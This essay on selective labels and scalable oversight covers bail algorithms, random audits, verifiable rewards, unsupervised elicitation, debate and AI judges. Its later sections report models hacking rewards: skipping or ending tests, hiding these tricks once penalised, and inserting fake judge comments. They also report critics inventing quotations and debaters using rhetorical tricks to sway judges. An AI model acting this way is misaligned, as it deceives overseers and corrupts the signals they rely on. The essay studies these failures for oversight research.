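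Arnold and colleagues used this method to study the inputs to bail algorithms as well as the outcome. They found that Black defendants had more prior felony convictions than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A conventional algorithm therefore scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points higher than equally risky white ones. To correct this, they subtract the excess from each input before training. If Black defendants average half a conviction more than white defendants with the same misconduct risk, the program subtracts 0.5 from each Black defendant's count. This removed the gap and made the average squared error 12.1% lower than the conventional algorithm's, an improvement they attribute to correcting for the missing outcomes. The corrected algorithm has to use race explicitly, which may be unlawful.

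The correction fills in outcomes for defendants whom judges jailed, but one of those outcomes is a new arrest, which still depends on how closely police watch each person. Missing a court date is a better outcome to train on in this respect, because the court knows who turned up. A missed date may still reflect a lack of transport or childcare more than an intention to flee.

Random assignment also lets researchers test an algorithm against judges without guessing at missing outcomes. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80. With the rates above, about 23 of the first judge's releases and 18 of the second's end in misconduct. The algorithm then chooses ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, so the outcome is known for everyone it would release. If seven of those ten went on to commit misconduct, about 16 cases remain, fewer than the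 stricter judge's 18, with the same number of people in jail. The comparison cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released someone the lenient judge would have jailed.

Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges, along with other methods, to estimate what an algorithm could achieve in bail decisions. In the 2018 version of their study, one simulated policy reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. They report that such gains are possible while also reducing racial disparities. These are upper figures from simulations, and real judges might ignore the algorithm or follow it selectively.

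### Choosing some cases at random

Shifts and judges differ by accident, and their differences may not affect decisions in the cases that matter. Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out that their natural experiment provides no evidence about patients whom even the highest-testing shifts would not test. An organisation can deliberately close this gap by choosing some cases at random and finding out the outcome for each.

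Tax authorities are well placed to do this. Under its National Research Program, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns in addition to those its usual methods select. Targeted audits find more unpaid tax per audit, but they mostly cover the kinds of return that the agency already suspects. Suppose an agency has always audited restaurants and never consultants. A model trained on its audits has no basis for predicting how many consultants underpay. If the agency audits 200 consultants at random and finds underpaid tax in 40% of cases, the true rate is probably between 33% and 47%, regardless of what its inspectors believed about consultants.

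Random audits can also show whether targeted ones are fair. University researchers working with the US Treasury reported in 2023 that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at about three to five times the rate of others, although its selection methods did not use race. They used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing returns among people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers. The results depended heavily on what was predicted, as they did with medical costs and chronic conditions. Choosing returns by the total tax underpaid would not have led to higher audit rates for Black claimants, but concentrating on wrongly claimed credits would have.

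Random selection removes bias from the choice of which cases get a label, but the person who assigns the label can still introduce errors. An auditor may overlook cash income that no bank reported, or judge unclear receipts more harshly for some taxpayers than for others. The random sample then measures what auditors find, which still differs from what people owe.

Each random audit also replaces a targeted one. If targeted audits find a problem 30% of the time and random ones 15% of the time, an agency that switches 1,000 audits from targeted to random finds 150 fewer problems. It can reduce this loss by giving suspicious returns a higher chance of selection, for example by randomly auditing half of them and 2% of the rest. Each audited return in the second group then counts as 50 returns in the estimate. This weighting keeps the estimate correct on average but makes it more variable, because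 one unusual return can shift it a lot.

Random decisions are much harder to accept when they could injure someone. If 1% of untested emergency patients had a blocked artery, 1,000 random catheterizations would find about ten blockages and expose about 990 people without one to a procedure that can damage an artery or cause kidney failure or a stroke. Random blood tests would be far easier to justify, even if they are less conclusive. In bail, jailing people at random would be indefensible and also useless, since no one can observe what a jailed person would have done if released. Releasing extra people at random would be informative, but some of them might hurt somebody who never agreed to take part in the experiment.

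One compromise is to randomise only close calls, where experts disagree and neither choice is clearly worse. Another is to use randomisation only to give people something they would not otherwise get, such as an interview in Cowgill's hiring experiment. Both limit the harm but miss some cases. Randomising close calls, for example, would probably not have found the high-risk patients whom doctors sent home without even an ECG, because those doctors did not consider them close calls.

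### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers of language models can replace the rater with a program. The model writes many attempts at a problem, and the program checks whether the final number is right, the code passes its tests, or every step of a formal proof follows from the last. Attempts that pass get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

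In the earlier example, training on labels from raters who liked confident answers raised the share of correct answers from 50% to 60% and the share of confident answers from 50% to 70%. Under the same formula with β = 1, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one raises the share of correct answers to 73% and leaves the share of confident answers at 50%. If every answer the model can write is wrong, they all earn 0 and training has no effect.

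Training on such outcomes can work very well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had used this method to raise a model's score on a mathematics contest for American high-school students from about 16% to over 70%. DeepSeek had not first trained the model on human-written solutions.

A check is still a proxy, and a person usually wrote it. Code can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's attempts at a hard task solve it properly and 1% exploit a hole in the tests. Both kinds earn the same reward, so training multiplies both by the same factor, and exploits remain ten times as common as real solutions no matter how much training is done. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a model in training had learned to pass programming tests without working code by ending the tests early or skipping them. When the researchers penalised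 it for describing such tricks in its written reasoning, it often kept using them without mentioning them.

Proof checkers are much harder to fool because they verify every step. The weak point is the statement to be proved, which somebody has to translate into formal language. If the translation leaves out a condition, the model may prove something trivial or irrelevant, and the checker will correctly accept it.

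Rewarding only correct final answers also encourages guessing. If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Deducting a quarter of a point for wrong answers would make the guess worth 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.125, so admitting ignorance would be better. Somebody has to set the size of that deduction by deciding how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Facts about mathematics or programming can't settle this, so it takes the kind of human judgement that the checker was supposed to replace.

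Training on outcomes that a program can check also has a selective labels problem. A program can check a sum or a proof but not whether advice to a grieving person was kind, so this training covers only part of what people use chatbots for. Getting better at mathematics may or may not make a model more honest about medicine, and a higher score on checkable problems doesn't show whether it has.

### Feedback after the consequences

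When no program can check an answer, developers can ask people to rate it after they know how it turned out. For example, suppose a shopper asks a chatbot whether a camera records in very high resolution, and the chatbot wrongly says yes. The shopper is pleased and gives the answer a high rating. If the developers wait to ask until the camera arrives, the shopper will give it a low rating. The rating changes only because the shopper now has information that the chatbot's wording could not influence.

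Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so researchers at Princeton tested a faster method in 2025. They used a language model to simulate what would happen after a user followed a chatbot's advice, and collected ratings only after showing the rater the simulated outcome. Chatbots trained on immediate ratings tended to please users while serving their goals badly, for example by hiding what a product lacked. Chatbots trained on these hindsight ratings served users' goals better, including in a study with human participants.

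Simulation weakens the independence that makes hindsight attractive. In the camera example, the simulator can look up the product's specification. For a question about health or a career, it has to predict the consequences from what it learned from human writing. If that writing contains a shared mistake, the simulated outcome will seem to confirm advice based on the same mistake.

Real consequences can mislead raters as well. Suppose two medicines interact badly in one person out of 100. If a chatbot wrongly calls the combination safe, 99 of 100 users will be satisfied, even in hindsight. If it correctly warns against the combination, all 100 will have the trouble of finding an alternative, and none will find out whether they avoided harm. When users rate the advice by how well it worked out for them, the wrong answer will get much better ratings. To reverse that result, developers would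 have to give the injured user's report far more weight than the others, or pool enough cases to measure the risk directly, as a drug trial does.

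## Can training do without human labels, or improve the judgements behind them?

Many judgements have no later outcome to compare them with. Two examples are whether a summary of a 400-page legal file left out the paragraph that mattered and whether an argument about animal welfare was sound. No program can check either one. A large language model may still contain better answers than its raters would give. Some researchers try to extract those answers without human labels, while others try to help human raters judge better.

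### Searching for answers that fit together

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe reads the language model's internal activity on each text and gives the probability that the text is true, p⁺ for the "yes" text and p⁻ for the "no" text. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

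[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, confidence, pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. But 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so the formula scores the truth and its exact opposite the same, much as with Armstrong and Mindermann's minus signs. In their tests, the researchers used whichever direction gave the higher accuracy.

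CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%.

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can satisfy the formula by splitting the questions into two groups according to any rule, such as whether the first letter is a vowel. If the probe answers "yes" with certainty to every question in one group and "no" with certainty to every question in the other, its penalty is exactly zero.

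The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, so the team tested whether it does. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Some of the CCS probes then separated the two words perfectly, and accuracy on whether the review was positive dropped to chance. In a more natural version, the prompt gave the opinion of Alice, supposedly an expert, and the probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's. People's opinions follow the negation rule just as facts do, so a probe that works like the human simulator passes the CCS test.

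### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a whole set of labels at once. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives each possible set of labels a score:

score = α × Σ log P(label | its case and all the other labelled cases) − number of contradictions

The sum is high when the pretrained model can predict each label from the others, and α sets how much weight this gets. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search could give every case the same label, which would be easy to predict but useless.

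Suppose the cases are the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", plus the reverse of each. The rule against contradictions allows only one claim from each pair to be true. If the claim about honesty is labelled true, the model will predict that the claim about correct code is true as well, so labelling both true scores better than labelling one true and the other false.

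Checking every possible set would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to about eight cases.
2. Pick another case and give it the label the model finds likeliest, given the labels so far.
3. If this contradicts an earlier label, try the consistent combinations and keep the best.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

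The table shows the accuracy of Llama models that learned from different labels.

| Task | Correct answers | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school maths solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Guessing which blogger is a man | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | 65.5% (human labels) | 65.2% | 68.0% |

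Models outdo people on only one task, the blog task. Five annotators averaged about 60%, while the model reached about 80% without human labels. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the test doesn't depend on raters' guesses. This is the best evidence here that a model can have an ability that the people who would label its training data lack.

ICM's 2.5-point gain on chatbot replies may have come from removing individual raters' inconsistency, as Goldberg's formulas did for psychologists. Each human training label came from one rater, but the test answers were majority votes by four. This test would still score an answer as correct if it reflected a bias that most raters share.

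Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant this way. They used ICM with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". They then trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train the assistant. A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two performed equally well on average, but the one trained with ICM's labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

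Anthropic's production reward model for Claude 4 Opus graded both assistants. That reward model presumably learned partly from human ratings, so equal scores can't show that either assistant avoided the raters' biases. People also wrote the instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to check whether a model interprets such instructions as intended.

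The method fails when the task description doesn't lead the model to the right concept. The researchers invented a person who likes only poems that mention the sun and asked ICM to label which poem was better, but it did no better than guessing. Making the labels coherent could not have revealed this preference, because the model had no reason to connect "better" with mentioning the sun.

### How much of this is elicitation?

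Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods did nearly as well on the same tasks. Showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correct ones. Random labels contain no information about the answers, so the examples must mostly have made the task clearer to the model. Feeding the model's predictions back as examples for the next round, and removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Matching the performance of correct labels on these benchmarks is therefore fairly easy.

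That benchmark also came from small datasets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 cases to about 30,000, accuracy from training on correct labels rose by roughly ten points. Most of the simple unsupervised methods gained nothing, and some fell to near chance. The team didn't test ICM at that size, partly because they had trouble getting it to work at all. When they tried it on chatbot replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

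The 90.9% on misconceptions should carry even less weight because ICM's consistency rule for this task required answers with the same correct label to receive the same predicted label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that isn't a national capital, and the suggested answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all marked false in the dataset. If the model could tell that one of these four was wrong, the rule would also give the other three the correct label.

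### When something stands out more than the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding tests so far in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used datasets where another pattern might be more prominent in the model's internal activity or predictions than the answer they wanted. They tested CCS, repeated prompting and several other methods, but not ICM.

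In the mathematics test, the model had to identify the correct one of two solutions. Adding a line in which a professor backed a randomly chosen solution cut most methods' accuracy by more than ten points. Extra exclamation marks and question marks usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The researchers suggest that the professor's view stood out more to the model than punctuation or grammar.

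A second dataset contained political statements with two labels each, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. When the prompt plainly asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method's answers matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. A third dataset contained comments from news sites. When the prompt asked just as plainly which comments were sexually explicit, most methods identified toxic comments about as well as explicit ones, or better.

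These methods were also overconfident about questions with no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed school mathematics with claims about what the law or government should do. The methods were often about as confident in the political claims as in the mathematics. One of them marked every politically liberal answer correct, according to the team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026).

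The researchers hoped that if the most salient pattern wasn't the truth, one of the next few might be. They combined up to 256 probes, each tracking a different pattern, and weighted them by how well they agreed with one another or by how well they did on an easy task with known answers. Some of these ensembles were the only methods to favour accuracy over leaning on the political statements, but they didn't do so on the news comments. Training one probe on the CCS formula and easy labelled cases together also helped only sometimes.

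A theoretical paper, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), gives a reason to expect both the successes and the failures. It treats coherence as a preference for answers that are simple to describe given the pretrained model. This preference works when pretraining has made the model a good approximation of the process that generates the correct answers. On this view, the supervision comes from the pretraining text. If medical texts repeat the clinicians' mistake about group B, that mistake is the coherent answer, and a search for labels that predict one another would find it. Shrivastava and colleagues make the same point about consistent and salient but mistaken human beliefs.

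### Training on the easy cases

Developers can also use human labels only where they are reliable. They train a model on questions people can answer confidently and hope it will handle harder ones the same way. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization.

This assumes that the model learns to pick correct answers, not answers that people would recognise as correct. As with the direct translator and the human simulator, the two give the same results on easy cases. In the clinic, the easy cases are patients whose illness any doctor could see. If they all have the textbook signs, a model may learn those signs as the definition of the disease and miss the same people in group B whom the clinicians missed.

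Canavan and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes trained on simple true and false statements transferred to harder multiple-choice questions. In their own test, they trained a probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to look for malicious sequences of computer commands. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUC, the ranking measure used in the undertesting study, was 0.87. No other method exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of the available examples were safe, as they would be in practice. The probe didn't need those examples, so their imbalance couldn't affect it.

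With an 8-billion-parameter model, however, the same probe scored only 0.67. It also failed the political and comment tests, where, like most of the other methods, it followed the more salient feature. The evidence suggests that easy-to-hard training is useful but that how far it generalizes is unpredictable. Measuring this in a given case requires correct labels for some hard questions.

### Debate in front of human judges

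Developers can also keep the human judge and try to make the task easier. In debate, a method proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Its proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone will recognise it once the other copy points it out.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate improves people's judgements, using 507 people as judges and ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half the judges started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in short turns. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a comparison called consultancy,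 where one model argued for a single answer, right or wrong, and the judge could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is probably real, but only 53 of 92 judges were right after the debate, which is not enough to rule out that they were still at chance (50%). Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Of all the judges who had read a debate on the question they were judging, 61.3% were right, compared with 75% of roughly the most confident quarter. A developer could train on the confident verdicts alone, but would have to discard most of the labels.

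An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate worked better than consultancy. Debate helped people with mainstream beliefs most, which is discouraging if the goal is to correct everyone else's beliefs.

Consultancy may be too weak a baseline, though, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the judge asks a model for the answer it would choose itself. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which none of the tested forms of help beat open consultancy. As of July 2025, the researchers knew of no published test in which any such method had beaten it with human judges and a modern frontier model. Carro and colleagues' result doesn't fill that gap, because they assigned their consultants' positions.

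Debaters can also win for bad reasons. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of them, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding, jargon, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. The 369 judges shifted towards the side using the trick by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. If an honest debater would normally win 58% of the time, a shift of that size towards the other side would reduce that to about 50%.

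The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so typical padding probably has less effect. No single trick had a clear effect on its own. The researchers also gave the trick to only one side in each debate, whereas training would give both debaters a reason to learn it. If both used it equally well, the effects might cancel out, but that can't be relied on.

### Written critiques, and training against a judge

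A judge may not need a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and another criticise or endorse it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In three of five combinations of models, judgements improved by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weighs correct and incorrect solutions equally, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

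In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong. The judges also checked less once they had a critique, and tended to summarise its claims instead of testing them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the finding is plausible for people too. A critique helps if the critic notices things the judge would miss and the judge still does some checking.

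The judge is more likely to be fooled during training, because the model has thousands of attempts at finding what works. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the share of votes in favour was the reward. The researchers used the correct answers to track accuracy but not to train the model.

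Without a critic, the judge's approval rose while accuracy fell. Among other tricks, the model had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments.

The team then trained the same model to also act as a critic, with a reward of 1 minus the solver's reward. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on correct answers, and it no longer declined after the peak. This stability matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

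The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it won almost every time by writing very long critiques, until the researchers limited them to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solutions it was attacking. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also point out that mathematics has clear answers, and that judges may find sound reasoning much harder to recognise on questions of value.

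### Do AI judges make the same mistakes?

The judges in those last two studies were language models. Companies increasingly use such models to write preference labels too, because the models are cheap and don't get tired. They can also be more accurate than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, AI judges given human-like profiles were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

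An AI judge learns from human writing, and usually from human ratings too, so better accuracy doesn't make it independent of human judgement. A model trained on GPT-4o's labels was no better at choosing between chatbot replies than one trained on labels from single human raters (65.2% and 65.5%). Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to train GPT-4o may limit its judgement.

Suppose people mislabel 300 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and an AI judge mislabels 200. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge will disagree with about 240 of the 300 human errors, and a developer can recheck those. If the judge's mistakes all fall on cases that people also get wrong, it will disagree with only 100 of the human errors and confirm the other 200, even though its accuracy is still 80%.

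Adding AI judges, like adding raters, helps little when they make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of three models that judged whether answers were correct. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge (89.55%), because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Carro and colleagues likewise found no significant gain from using seven AI judges instead of three.

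Letting AI judges discuss a case can make their judgements worse. In Carro and colleagues' three-judge panels of identical models, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. In three-judge panels that mixed models from different companies, those who were right gave up their answer 18.7% of the time, and those who were wrong switched to the right one 25.8% of the time. Variety therefore seems to help, although this reversal could be due to chance. The evidence is clearer for mixed panels of seven, where discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

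Even models from different companies learned from much of the same human text. A developer could look for model judges whose mistakes differ, but *SLMJury* points out that this requires knowing which individual cases each judge gets wrong, and nobody has that information when the judges are in use.
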